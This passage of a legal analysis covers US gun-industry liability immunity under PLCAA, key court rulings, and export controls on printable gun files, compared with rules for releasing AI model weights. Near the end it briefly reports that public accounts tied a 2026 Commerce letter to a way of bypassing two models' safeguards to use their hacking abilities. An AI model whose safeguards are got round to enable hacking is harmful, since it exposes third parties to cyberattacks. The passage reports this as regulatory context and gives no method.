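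For years, companies sold kits for making guns at home without taking part in this system. They argued that an unfinished frame was not yet a firearm, so they needed no licence and had no duty to check their customers. People call the finished weapons "ghost guns" because they have no serial number. Everytown Law cites federal figures showing that the number of ghost guns police submitted for tracing rose by 1,083% from 2017 to 2021. A federal rule issued in 2022 brought many of these kits under the Gun Control Act, and the US Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

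Kit sellers without licences also lacked the immunity. In *Tretta v. Osman*, a man legally barred from having guns bought a kit and built a pistol, which his son used to kill two classmates and injure three others. A survivor sued the kit's seller, and a Los Angeles judge held that a company with no licence could not invoke PLCAA. A federal judge in New York reached the same conclusion about other unlicensed sellers in 2024. As a side effect, the 2022 rule lets kit companies that obtain licences claim the immunity for products that count as firearms or components.

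The immunity covers a trade in which the government knows who the sellers are and can often find out who bought a particular gun. Open-weight release has no comparable system of licences and records.

### Whether publishers of gun files are covered

Someone who publishes only a file for printing a gun almost certainly cannot claim the immunity. Without a licence, the publisher is not a manufacturer or seller of firearms under the Act, and the judges in the kit cases have refused immunity on that ground.

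A licence would probably not help the publisher, because the file is not a qualified product. It is not a weapon, a frame or ammunition, and courts have generally understood a component as something integral to the gun's operation, whereas a finished gun does not contain the file. The Act protects a manufacturer only "with respect to a qualified product", and the person who ran the printer made the gun. This weakens any argument by the publisher that it is a licensed maker of firearms and that the injury resulted from the misuse of a firearm, the printed gun. *Ileto* supports that reading, since China North could not use its ammunition business to protect its gun business. In 2025 a Kentucky trial court also refused to apply the Act to a licensed maker and a licensed distributor because the products at issue were accessories.

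Even the printed gun may not qualify, because the Act covers products that have moved in interstate or foreign commerce, and a gun printed at home may never have done so. A licensed company that sold a kit with the files would have a better case for immunity, but only for the kit.

Everytown Law's chapter on who is covered cites no ruling about a defendant who had published only files, so this conclusion rests on the definitions and on cases about other products. Congress passed the Act eight years before the dispute over printable pistols began, so the Act's silence on them is weak evidence of what Congress would have wanted. Without the immunity, a publisher would face ordinary state tort law, as gun makers did before 2005.

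### Constitutional challenges

Plaintiffs have challenged the Act on many constitutional grounds. Those with cases pending in 2005 argued that Congress had violated the separation of powers by telling judges how to decide those cases. Others have relied on free speech, due process, equal protection and the ban on taking property without compensation. Everytown Law, which represents plaintiffs in such cases, acknowledges that courts have rejected these arguments almost uniformly.

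*Gustafson* came closest to succeeding. In 2020 a panel of Pennsylvania's intermediate appeals court declared the Act unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that decision and heard the case again with nine judges. Seven of them thought the Act barred the parents' suit, and five thought the Act was constitutional. The suit still survived, five to four, because three judges found the Act unconstitutional, one found that it did not apply, and one found both.

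The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed that result 6-0 on 31 March 2025. The parents had argued that the Act exceeded Congress's power over interstate commerce because it regulated state law, not business. Justice Mundy answered that the Act applies only to companies in interstate or foreign commerce and to products that have already moved in it. She thought Congress could reasonably conclude that the lawsuits burdened that commerce.

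The parents' other main argument relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. Under it, Congress may not order state legislatures to pass laws or forbid them to. A group of constitutional scholars pointed out that a company can lose its immunity by knowingly breaking a statute, but not by breaching an ordinary judge-made duty of care. They said Congress was in effect choosing which branch of a state's government could make its law. Mundy replied that states remain free to make law through either branch, and that the Act displaces the suits it covers whichever branch created them. State judges must also apply valid federal law. Her reply answers the constitutional objection, but the Act still treats statutes and judge-made duties differently in practice.

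The parents then asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. The federal government opposed the request in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2025), and the Court refused to hear the case on 15 December (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025). The refusal set no precedent, but it left the Pennsylvania ruling in place. Members of every Congress since 2013 have also introduced bills to repeal all or part of the Act.

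### Effects on lawsuits and gun sales

The Act has not ended lawsuits against the industry. Besides the Walmart and Milwaukee verdicts, Baltimore won $62 million in 2025 from Hanover Armory, a large distributor of ghost-gun kits. But Everytown Law argues that the Act discouraged suits for nearly two decades and led courts to dismiss some good ones. That is plausible, but we can't tell from verdicts how many cases lawyers declined to bring. Gun suits were also rare before the Act. Senator Jack Reed told the Senate in 2005 that the industry had been involved in only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed from 1993 to 2003, though that figure doesn't account for how much each suit cost.

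The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 study by Mark Gius that found the Act raised handgun production and sales but had little effect on rifles and shotguns. This fits the industry's claim that lawsuits threatened the supply of guns. But it is only one study, and the Act took effect in every state on the same day, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes in the market. Production and sales figures also cannot show whether the Act led to more deaths or made manufacturers slower to add safety features.

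## The exception for companies that knowingly break the law

PLCAA's remaining exception applies to a manufacturer or seller that "knowingly violated a State or Federal statute applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call it the predicate exception because the suit depends on an underlying, or predicate, violation. For most victims of gun crime, it is the only way to sue a manufacturer, since the negligent entrustment clause covers only sellers and the defect clause doesn't apply when firing the gun was a crime. It also gives state legislatures some control over the immunity, because they can pass new statutes whose violation triggers the exception.

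### What a plaintiff has to show

A plaintiff must identify a qualifying statute and show that the company knowingly violated it and that the violation is closely enough connected to the injury. Congress's first example is a company that falsifies or omits a required sales record, or helps someone lie about a fact that bears on whether a sale is legal. The second is a company that helps someone sell a gun when it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that the real buyer is legally barred from having one.

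A New York case closely fits these examples. A student who was shot in 2003 sued with his father, alleging that an Ohio dealer had sold a trafficker 87 handguns in a single transaction, including the one used in the shooting. The Congressional Research Service reports that in *Williams v. Beemiller* (2012), a state appeals court let their suit proceed against the dealer, the distributor and the manufacturer. They had alleged that all three knowingly violated the Gun Control Act, which forbids false entries in sales records.

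The statute must also set a standard of conduct. A 1990 District of Columbia law made manufacturers of assault weapons strictly liable for injuries. In 2008, the District's highest court held that this law could not support a suit under the exception because it did not require companies to operate in any particular way. A legislature that wants to let victims sue under the exception therefore has to give companies a duty they can breach.

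### Which statutes count

Most of the litigation has been about the word "applicable". New York City sued gun suppliers in 2000 and later relied on the state's criminal nuisance law, which forbids knowingly or recklessly endangering a considerable number of people. The city argued that a statute is applicable to gun sales if a court could apply it to them. The suppliers argued that only statutes that expressly regulate guns qualify.

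The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected both readings in *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008). It held that the exception covers statutes that expressly regulate guns, statutes that courts have applied to gun sales, and statutes that clearly implicate the buying and selling of guns without naming them. The nuisance law fit none of these categories. Both sides agreed that no court had applied it to gun suppliers for this sort of conduct.

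A year later, *Ileto v. Glock* raised the question in California, which has written its general negligence and nuisance rules into a statutory code. The plaintiffs argued that this made the rules statutes. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, disagreed. Most states leave the same rules to judges, so the plaintiffs' reading would have let Californians bring suits that the Act barred elsewhere, and the judges thought Congress had wanted national uniformity. Congress had also expressly preserved two tort claims, negligent entrustment and negligence per se, which suggested to the court that it had meant to bar the others. The court declined to say what other statutes might qualify, so *Ileto* settles only that general tort rules don't fall within the exception just because a state has codified them.

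State courts have read the exception more broadly. In 2007, an Indiana appeals court held that the state's nuisance statute qualified, which helped the city of Gary's suit proceed. The court added that Gary had alleged violations of gun regulations in any case, and the Ninth Circuit gave the ruling little weight for that reason.

The Connecticut Supreme Court gave the exception its broadest reading in *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019). Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 sued the companies that made and sold the gunman's rifle under the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, a general consumer-protection law that does not mention guns. They alleged that the companies had advertised the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings". They said the gunman had dreamed as a child of joining the army and chose this rifle from those available to him because its advertising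 associated it with the military.

The Connecticut judges consulted dictionaries from the time of the Act and concluded that "applicable" mainly means capable of being applied, much as New York City had argued. They reasoned that consumer-protection laws had long been the main way to police the wrongful marketing of dangerous goods, and that Congress must have known this. They also thought their decision was consistent with the Second Circuit's test, because courts had already applied the Connecticut statute to gun sales.

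Part of the Connecticut court's reasoning now looks weaker. The court relied on a finding in the Act in which Congress criticised liability for harm "solely caused by others", and inferred that Congress had not meant to protect companies whose own advertising contributed to a shooting. In *Gustafson*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to let the word "solely" in the Act's statement of purposes narrow its operative text. But the Connecticut court's argument about the meaning of "applicable" does not depend on that finding.

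Remington, the main defendant, went bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020. The families settled for $73 million in 2022, so no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced the gunman. That would have been hard to prove. In *Merrill*, nobody could show that the San Francisco gunman had even seen Navegar's brochure.

Every state has some law against unfair or deceptive trade practices, so the exception would be much broader if other courts followed Connecticut. The US Supreme Court has not decided whether these laws trigger the exception. Its only decision on the exception concerned federal gun-trafficking laws, which clearly do.

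### Mexico's suit against the manufacturers

The Mexican government sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor in a Massachusetts federal court in 2021. It said that as many as 90% of the guns recovered at crime scenes in Mexico came from the United States. The Congressional Research Service gives a lower share, 67.3% of the guns that US authorities traced for Mexico from 2019 to 2024. Both figures suggest a large illegal trade into Mexico, which had only two legal gun shops when the suit began.

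Most of Mexico's claims were for negligence, and everyone agreed that the Act's general ban covered them. Mexico therefore had to show that the manufacturers had knowingly broken a gun law. It alleged that they had aided and abetted dealers who made illegal sales, not that they had made such sales themselves. Federal law treats someone who aids a federal crime as guilty of that crime.

Much of Mexico's complaint resembled the *Hamilton* plaintiffs' case from the 1990s. Manufacturers sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, who sell to the public. Mexico alleged that a small minority of dealers made most of the sales to Mexican traffickers, often through straw purchasers or without background checks. It said the manufacturers knew who these dealers were and kept supplying them for profit. It also said the manufacturers had failed to supervise dealers or to stop them selling guns in bulk,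 at gun shows or from their homes.

Mexico also objected to the guns themselves. The companies made military-style rifles, and guns with serial numbers that criminals could remove. Colt sold pistols called "El Jefe" and "El Grito", and another with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Mexico said the companies made these choices to attract the cartels.

The trial judge dismissed the case in 2022. A federal appeals court revived it in 2024, finding it plausible that the manufacturers had aided the illegal sales and that this had proximately caused Mexico's losses. On 5 June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), with Justice Kagan writing the opinion. Mexico did not have to prove its case at that stage, but the Court held that it had not alleged facts that made aiding and abetting plausible.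 The Court therefore did not consider proximate cause.

### Why ordinary sales were not aiding and abetting

Kagan began with the general federal rule that an aider and abettor must do something to further a crime and must intend to help it happen. She used a formula from a 1938 opinion by the appeals judge Learned Hand, which requires the helper to take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Knowing that a crime is likely does not meet this test.

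She also drew several specific points from earlier cases. A helper is usually liable for aiding particular crimes, and can be liable for aiding a whole category of crime only if the help is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to prevent a crime rarely counts as aiding it unless the law separately requires the person to act. An ordinary merchant is not liable for every misuse of its goods, even if it knows some customers will misuse them.

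In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy supplied morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This doctor bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Supreme Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction.

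In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued several social-media companies, claiming the companies knew that ISIS supporters were recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had not done enough to remove them. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because the companies had given ISIS no special treatment or encouragement and had the same distant relationship with its supporters as with a billion other users. The Court did not hold the companies liable just because they could have taken steps to reduce the harm.

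Kagan thought Mexico's case was much closer to *Twitter*. She had "little doubt" that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico itself said the manufacturers sold to honest and dishonest dealers on equal terms, while the pharmacy in *Direct Sales* had encouraged one lawbreaker to buy more. She found it "far from clear" that continuing to supply a known rogue dealer on ordinary terms could ever be aiding and abetting.

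She did not have to settle that point, because she did not think Mexico had plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, not to dealers. Mexico had not named the guilty dealers, and it acknowledged that government agencies only sporadically told companies where crime guns had come from. Mexico cited a 2010 newspaper article listing the twelve dealers that had sold the most guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes. But according to the article, those dealers might simply sell many guns or be near the border. In *Hamilton*, New York's judges had raised the same doubt about sales volume.

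The Court rejected the other allegations more quickly. Kagan wrote that responsible manufacturers might well restrict their dealers, but that not doing so was a failure to act in an already highly regulated industry. Military-style rifles are legal and popular with ordinary buyers, and guns with Spanish names may appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. Federal law does not require manufacturers to make serial numbers impossible to remove. Kagan added that accepting Mexico's theory would have let the exception "swallow most of the rule".

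Under the decision, a plaintiff might still succeed by naming a dealer, showing that the manufacturer knew of the dealer's illegal sales, and proving that it gave the dealer special terms or pushed the dealer to order more. This is hard to prove, and a manufacturer can largely avoid liability by learning little about its customers, which is the "see-no-evil" approach to distribution that Mexico had complained of.

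The Court did not decide whether the manufacturers had been careless, which is a separate question from whether they wanted to help criminals. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on a legal blog, points out that the justices had no occasion to consider negligence, because negligence alone cannot defeat the immunity.

Kagan's account of aiding and abetting is a general rule of federal law, so it would matter to a company that offers model weights to everyone on the same terms. But state courts can define it differently in suits under state law.

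The Supreme Court took a similar approach to copyright in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing music illegally. The Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe, and that knowing they do so is not enough. A plaintiff can show intent by proving that the provider encouraged the infringement or tailored the service to it. The ruling is about copyright, so it doesn't change the test for aiding a crime or interpret PLCAA, but it makes it harder to argue that the Mexico decision reflects something specific to guns.

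### What Thomas and Jackson added

Justice Thomas agreed with the result but suggested that a "violation" might require an earlier finding of guilt or liability, not just an allegation in the plaintiff's own suit. Otherwise, a company accused of a crime might have to defend itself without the protections of a criminal trial, even if prosecutors had decided not to charge it or a jury had acquitted it.

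Thomas called this reading only arguable, and no other justice joined him. If courts adopted it, victims would usually have to wait for a prosecutor or regulator to win first. A plaintiff could answer that Congress expressly required a conviction in another exception but not in this one, much as the Pennsylvania judges reasoned in *Gustafson*.

Justice Jackson thought the main flaw in Mexico's case was that it did not identify specific statutory violations. Mexico objected instead to industry-wide practices that legislatures had chosen not to ban. In her view, Congress passed the Act so that elected bodies would set the industry's duties, and the exception preserves liability for breaching duties "that the People, rather than the courts, had chosen to impose". She wrote only for herself, but her reasoning supports states that have since imposed new duties.

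### New York's law for the gun industry

New York did so in July 2021 with section 898 of its General Business Law. The statute's sponsors designed it to satisfy the predicate exception. It places two duties on what it calls gun industry members:

- They must not knowingly or recklessly create, maintain or contribute to a condition in New York that endangers public health or safety, through conduct that is unlawful or unreasonable.
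- If they make, market, import or sell guns in New York, they must use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their products from being sold, held or used unlawfully there.

The controls include screening, security and stock-keeping practices that prevent theft and sales to straw purchasers, traffickers, people legally barred from having guns, and people likely to hurt themselves or others. Public officials and private victims can both sue. In *Hamilton*, New York's highest court had refused to impose a duty of care on manufacturers towards victims of gun crime. The legislature then imposed something close to that duty by statute.

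The first duty closely follows the criminal nuisance law that the Second Circuit had rejected in 2008, but names the gun industry. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association, and fourteen companies sued to have section 898 struck down before anyone had enforced it against them. They said New York was bringing back the suits that Congress had abolished.

The Second Circuit upheld the law in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James*, decided on 10 July 2025, five weeks after the Mexico ruling. Judge Lee, writing for the court, found the main question easy under its 2008 test, because Section 898 expressly regulates guns and is therefore a statute applicable to their sale or marketing. The industry argued that a qualifying statute must impose concrete obligations like those in Congress's two examples, not a general duty to be reasonable. Lee answered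 that Congress had introduced the examples with the word "including", which normally means that a list is not complete.

The two sides also disagreed about the Act's purpose. The companies said Congress wanted to end remote theories of liability, whether they came from courts or legislatures. New York said Congress wanted to stop judges and juries from inventing such theories, and had left legislatures free to act. Lee found some support for both views in the Act's text, but no clear sign that Congress meant to stop state legislatures from creating ways to sue.

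A harder problem is that section 898 allows some suits that the federal exception does not. It covers reckless conduct as well as knowing violations, and it does not expressly require proximate cause. The court did not have to resolve this, because the companies had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law in all its applications and fails if some of them are valid. Lee gave the hypothetical example of a manufacturer that knowingly fails to run background checks and unlawfully sells a gun to someone who then shoots the plaintiff.

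The companies' other constitutional arguments also failed. They said that the word "reasonable" was too vague, but the court replied that many laws use a standard of reasonableness. They also said that New York was regulating business in other states, and the court replied that each of these companies shipped guns or ammunition directly into New York. A company with no such link could still raise that second objection if New York sued it.

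Judge Jacobs agreed with the result but called the law "nothing short of an attempt to end-run PLCAA". He noted that Governor Cuomo had promised at the signing that it would "right the wrong" done by PLCAA. The majority thought the officials' motives were irrelevant because only the statute's text and enforcement mattered.

Jacobs felt bound by the 2008 decision but would have decided that case differently. He would accept only statutes that deal specifically with guns and are clear enough for companies to comply "with confidence". He feared that legal costs and damages could otherwise destroy the industry. He expected companies to challenge individual suits under section 898, and he urged trial judges to quickly dismiss any suit that lacked a knowing violation or proximate cause.

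The second duty will probably be the hardest to apply in those cases, because a company knows what controls it has but may not know that a jury will later find them unreasonable. If "knowingly" requires only knowledge of the facts, section 898 could support many suits. But if the company must also know that its controls fall short of the law, plaintiffs may need evidence such as a police warning that the company ignored. Lee's opinion leaves that question for later cases.

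The industry asked the US Supreme Court to review the Second Circuit's decision, with support from 77 members of Congress, according to the docket for *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Letitia James* (2026). The Court refused on 15 June 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law allowing lawsuits*). The refusal leaves section 898 in force and the Second Circuit's decision binding on federal courts in its three states, but it is not a ruling that the law is valid.

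The Congressional Research Service reports that California and New Jersey also adopted consumer-protection laws for the gun industry after *Soto*. Such laws avoid much of the dispute about general statutes because they name the industry they regulate. They also make a manufacturer's exposure to liability vary from state to state, although the Ninth Circuit thought Congress wanted uniformity.

### The Washington school shooting case

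A lawsuit under Virginia law has tested the older approach, which relies on general advertising laws. On 22 April 2022 a 23-year-old man fired about 239 shots at the Edmund Burke School in Washington, D.C., from an apartment across the street, and then killed himself. He badly wounded Karen Lowy, who was waiting to collect her daughter, and Antonio Harris, a security guard. Lowy and Harris sued more than a dozen makers of guns, accessories and ammunition under Virginia's false-advertising and consumer-protection statutes. They alleged that the companies aimed violent, militaristic advertising at impulsive young men, and accused some of the companies of negligence and of violating state and federal machine-gun laws.

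A federal trial judge in Virginia dismissed the suits in July 2024. He ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the constitutional requirement that anyone suing in federal court have an injury "fairly traceable" to the defendant's conduct. He also ruled that PLCAA barred the claims.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, revived the suits on 11 February 2026 by two votes to one. Judge King (2026), in *Lowy v. Daniel Defense, LLC*, held that the plaintiffs had alleged enough of a connection to have standing. He did not decide whether PLCAA barred their claims. King reasoned that once the trial judge had concluded that he had no power to hear the case, anything he said about the Act was only advisory, so the appeals court set those rulings aside and sent the case back.

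*Lowy* is therefore not precedent for the view that general advertising laws satisfy the predicate exception. Its finding on standing does not establish proximate cause either, because standing requires only traceability, which is a looser test than proximate cause. The plaintiffs may still lose on both points.

The companies asked the US Supreme Court to step in, and the docket for *Daniel Defense, LLC, et al., Petitioners v. Karen Lowy* (2026) shows that West Virginia and 21 other states supported them. The justices were due to discuss the petition on 4 December. On 7 December the Court declined to halt the suits, according to Edwards (2026) in *Supreme Court Punts on Gun Industry's Latest Legal Fight*, an article on a gun-rights site. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 12/7/2026* (2026) records that the Court turned down 15 gun-related petitions that morning and that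 no justice wrote a statement about any of them. The trial court in Virginia can now reconsider the PLCAA defence in light of the Mexico decision.

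## Federal export controls on printable gun files

PLCAA applies only after someone has been hurt and sues. In the dispute over printable guns, the federal government used arms export law to try to stop publication before any injury occurred.

Defense Distributed began posting gun files in late 2012. In May 2013 it released the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that is mostly printed plastic. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. On 8 May the State Department wrote to the group and told it to take its files down until officials had decided whether the files needed a licence, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the main appeals ruling in the dispute. The group complied, but copies had already reached file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay, where they remained three years later.

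### Why posting a file counted as an export

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the President control exports of "defense articles". The State Department applies it through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which include a list of controlled items called the Munitions List. In 2013 the list covered ordinary handguns and rifles as well as military weapons. It also covered "technical data", the information needed to design, make or repair them, such as blueprints and instructions. Exporting any of this without a licence can bring a fine of more than a million dollars and up to twenty years in prison.

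The regulations then defined an export to include disclosing technical data to a foreign person, "whether in the United States or abroad". Anyone in the world can open a public website, so the State Department reasoned that Defense Distributed, a Texas group, was exporting its files by posting them online. Americans could lawfully download the same files and print a gun for their own use. The group also sold the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine. The department restricted exports only of the files the machine used to cut a rifle's receiver, not of the machine or its manual.

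ITAR exempts information in the "public domain", such as material available in bookshops and libraries. The State Department maintained that this exemption covered only information that was already public. On that reading, the export rules required people to get approval before publishing controlled information for the first time.

Defense Distributed asked the department to decide which of its files the rules covered. The regulations call for a decision within 45 days, but the department took nearly two years and cleared only some of the files. Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit noted that in almost forty years of these controls, the department had never before tried to enforce them against files posted on the internet.

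### The Fifth Circuit's refusal of an injunction

In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in a Texas federal court. They asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend the licensing requirement until the court decided the case. The trial judge refused. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld that decision by two votes to one in September 2016.

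Judge Davis, writing for the majority, compared the harm of wrongly refusing the injunction with the harm of wrongly granting it. If the court refused it and the group later won, the group would have lost its constitutional rights for a time. If the court granted it and the government later won, any files posted in the meantime "would remain online essentially forever". The majority considered the second harm worse because it was permanent and concerned national security. The court therefore did not decide whether the files were speech, whether posting them was an export, or whether the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint.

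The plaintiffs objected that the Liberator files were already freely available. Davis answered that the plaintiffs planned to post many new files, including the milling files for the Ghost Gunner, so most of the potential harm had not happened yet.

Jones dissented, arguing that "export" ordinarily means sending goods to another country in the course of trade, not giving information away on a website. She also thought the department's reading made the public-domain exemption meaningless, since foreigners can also visit American libraries and buy American newspapers. Justice Department lawyers had repeatedly advised in the late 1970s and early 1980s that reviewing unclassified technical data before publication would probably be unconstitutional. Even if some licensing were allowed, Jones wrote, the export rules lacked the safeguards the Supreme Court requires: a short, fixed delay, a prompt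 court decision, and a requirement that the government go to court to justify suppressing speech.

Davis's argument is strong for files that nobody else has, but it does little to justify keeping the Liberator off one website. It could also apply to almost any digital file, because copied files can't be reliably recalled. The argument is limited mainly by how serious a danger the government can show, and Jones complained that the majority had accepted a bare reference to national security.

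The same reasoning would help the government in a dispute over model weights, which are just as hard to recall, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel stress in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). A Texas developer that wanted to publish while challenging a licensing rule could be denied a preliminary injunction, as Defense Distributed was, without any court deciding whether weights are speech. Even if the developer eventually won, its model might be obsolete by then.

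The full Fifth Circuit voted nine to five against rehearing the case. In its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017), the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, and the Court declined to hear it in January 2018.

### The settlement and the states' lawsuits

In April 2018 the government was still arguing that printable guns threatened world peace and national security. It agreed to settle later that month, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law (2019). The State Department promised to change the Munitions List temporarily so that Defense Distributed could distribute its files immediately, and to send the group a letter authorizing publication. BloombergQuint dates the settlement itself to June.

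Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle to stop it. On 31 July, a day before Defense Distributed planned to relaunch its online library, a federal judge blocked the change. In November 2019 he ruled it unlawful, partly because the department had not given Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires before an item leaves the list.

The government had already proposed, in May 2018, to move most non-military guns and their technical data from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. The final rules came out in January 2020. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained that these guns had a large civilian market for hunting and sport. It said it was not deregulating them, because exporters would still need its authorization.

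Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia also challenged this transfer, and another Seattle judge blocked it in March 2020, but only for the gun files. For more than a year, Commerce controlled exports of the guns while the State Department kept control of the files for printing them.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that block in April 2021. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), two of the three judges held that courts could not review the transfer. They relied on two statutes, summarised by the legal research service Midpage. A 1989 law bars courts from reviewing the government's decision to designate something a defense article, and the majority read this to cover removing an item from the list as well as adding one. A 2018 law exempts Commerce's export decisions from several provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal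 rules. The transfer of the files took effect on 26 May 2021 (Federal Register, 2021).

Reason, a libertarian magazine, pointed out that the ruling was not based on the First Amendment. Eight years after the State Department's letter, no appeals court had decided whether the government may require a licence to publish a gun file. The litigation had mainly shown how much the controls depend on who runs the executive branch. One administration blocked the files, the next tried to release them, and the Ninth Circuit left the states with little chance of stopping the change in court. The same two statutes would probably make it hard for a publisher to challenge stricter controls, though it could still raise constitutional claims.

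### Commerce's rule on machine-ready files

Commerce's export rules treat publication very differently from the State Department's reading of ITAR. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, unclassified technology or software falls outside the rules once someone makes it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, and the publisher does not need permission first. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, attributes the exemption to First Amendment values of free access to information. The exemption also has a practical basis, because requiring a licence to send something abroad achieves little when people there can already read it.

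Moving gun files to Commerce would therefore have ended export controls on each file as soon as someone posted it. Commerce prevented this with section 734.7(c), an exception to the exemption for published material. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the exception covers files for producing a firearm, frame or receiver that are posted on the internet in an electronic format "such as AMF or G-code" and are ready for insertion into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment. Anyone who wants to post such a file where foreigners can download it needs a licence.

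The exception depends on how much skill the user still needs. Someone learning gunsmithing from a book must understand the instructions and do the work, whereas G-code is a list of movements that a machine carries out by itself. The Fifth Circuit's majority had worried about the same thing when it wrote that the ability to make untraceable guns "with virtually no technical skill" was not yet widespread.

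Commerce's rules still require a licence for ready-to-print receiver files, but the requirement doesn't cover files for other parts, such as magazines, or instructions in a printed book. The states therefore overstated the effect on receiver files when they told the Ninth Circuit that the transfer to Commerce "would effectively deregulate" the files. The gun-control group Everytown repeated the claim when it criticised gaps in Commerce's rules.

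It is less clear whether the exception covers a CAD file that the user must first convert for a particular printer. Jones had pointed out that such a file does not direct a machine until other software translates it. A publisher could therefore argue that the file isn't "ready for insertion". But the rule names AMF as an example, and AMF files also describe an object's shape and normally need the same kind of conversion. Commerce could reasonably reply that a step the printer's own software performs doesn't count.

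Encryption software is another exception. Under section 734.7(b), it stays under export control after publication unless its source code meets conditions set out elsewhere in the regulations. Commerce can therefore attach conditions to publication without requiring a licence for each release.

### Why the AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first US export control written for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, generally required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The bureau feared that hostile states would steal or divert the weights and use them for weapons development, cyberattacks and surveillance. It chose to control weights because a model's basic design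 is often public or easy to work out, while training new weights takes enormous computing power.

The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computer operations, including any later fine-tuning, but did not cover published weights. *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the rule used section 734.7's ordinary definition of publication, so whether an open model counted as published depended on the terms of its licence. A developer that forbade people to redistribute its model might have lost the exemption.

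According to the National Law Review, the rule also exempted any closed model that took less computing to train than the most advanced published one, so if a company released a larger open model, every closed model below that level could be exported freely. The bureau evidently saw little point in restricting exports of a closed model when foreigners could download an open one trained on a similar scale.

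Oddly, this meant that a company needed a licence to send its closed weights abroad, unless it qualified for an exception, but could have posted them on the internet for everyone, including the hostile states the rule was meant to exclude. The gun rule works the opposite way, because posting a machine-ready file triggers section 734.7(c).

Companies never had to comply with the control on weights. Two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it, effective 19 November 2026.

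### US controls since the June 2026 directive

No US export rule now singles out model weights, and published weights fall outside Commerce's export regulations. Weights that a company keeps private can still come under general restrictions, such as those on exports to military-intelligence agencies in certain countries. The November rule instead targets computing power, partly by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. This could slow the Chinese developers who make the best open models, but it does not affect the models they have already released. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if the government applies them at the right chokepoints, and computing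 power is an obvious candidate.

Commerce can also act against a single company without writing a general rule. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and barred access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Public reports linked the letter to a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

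The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the letter unprecedented in treating a model itself as controlled technology and remote access to it as an export. Since 2009, Commerce had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they never received the underlying technology or source code. Commerce exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and, according to Digital Policy Alert, ended the directive on 30 June, a week after one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn it.

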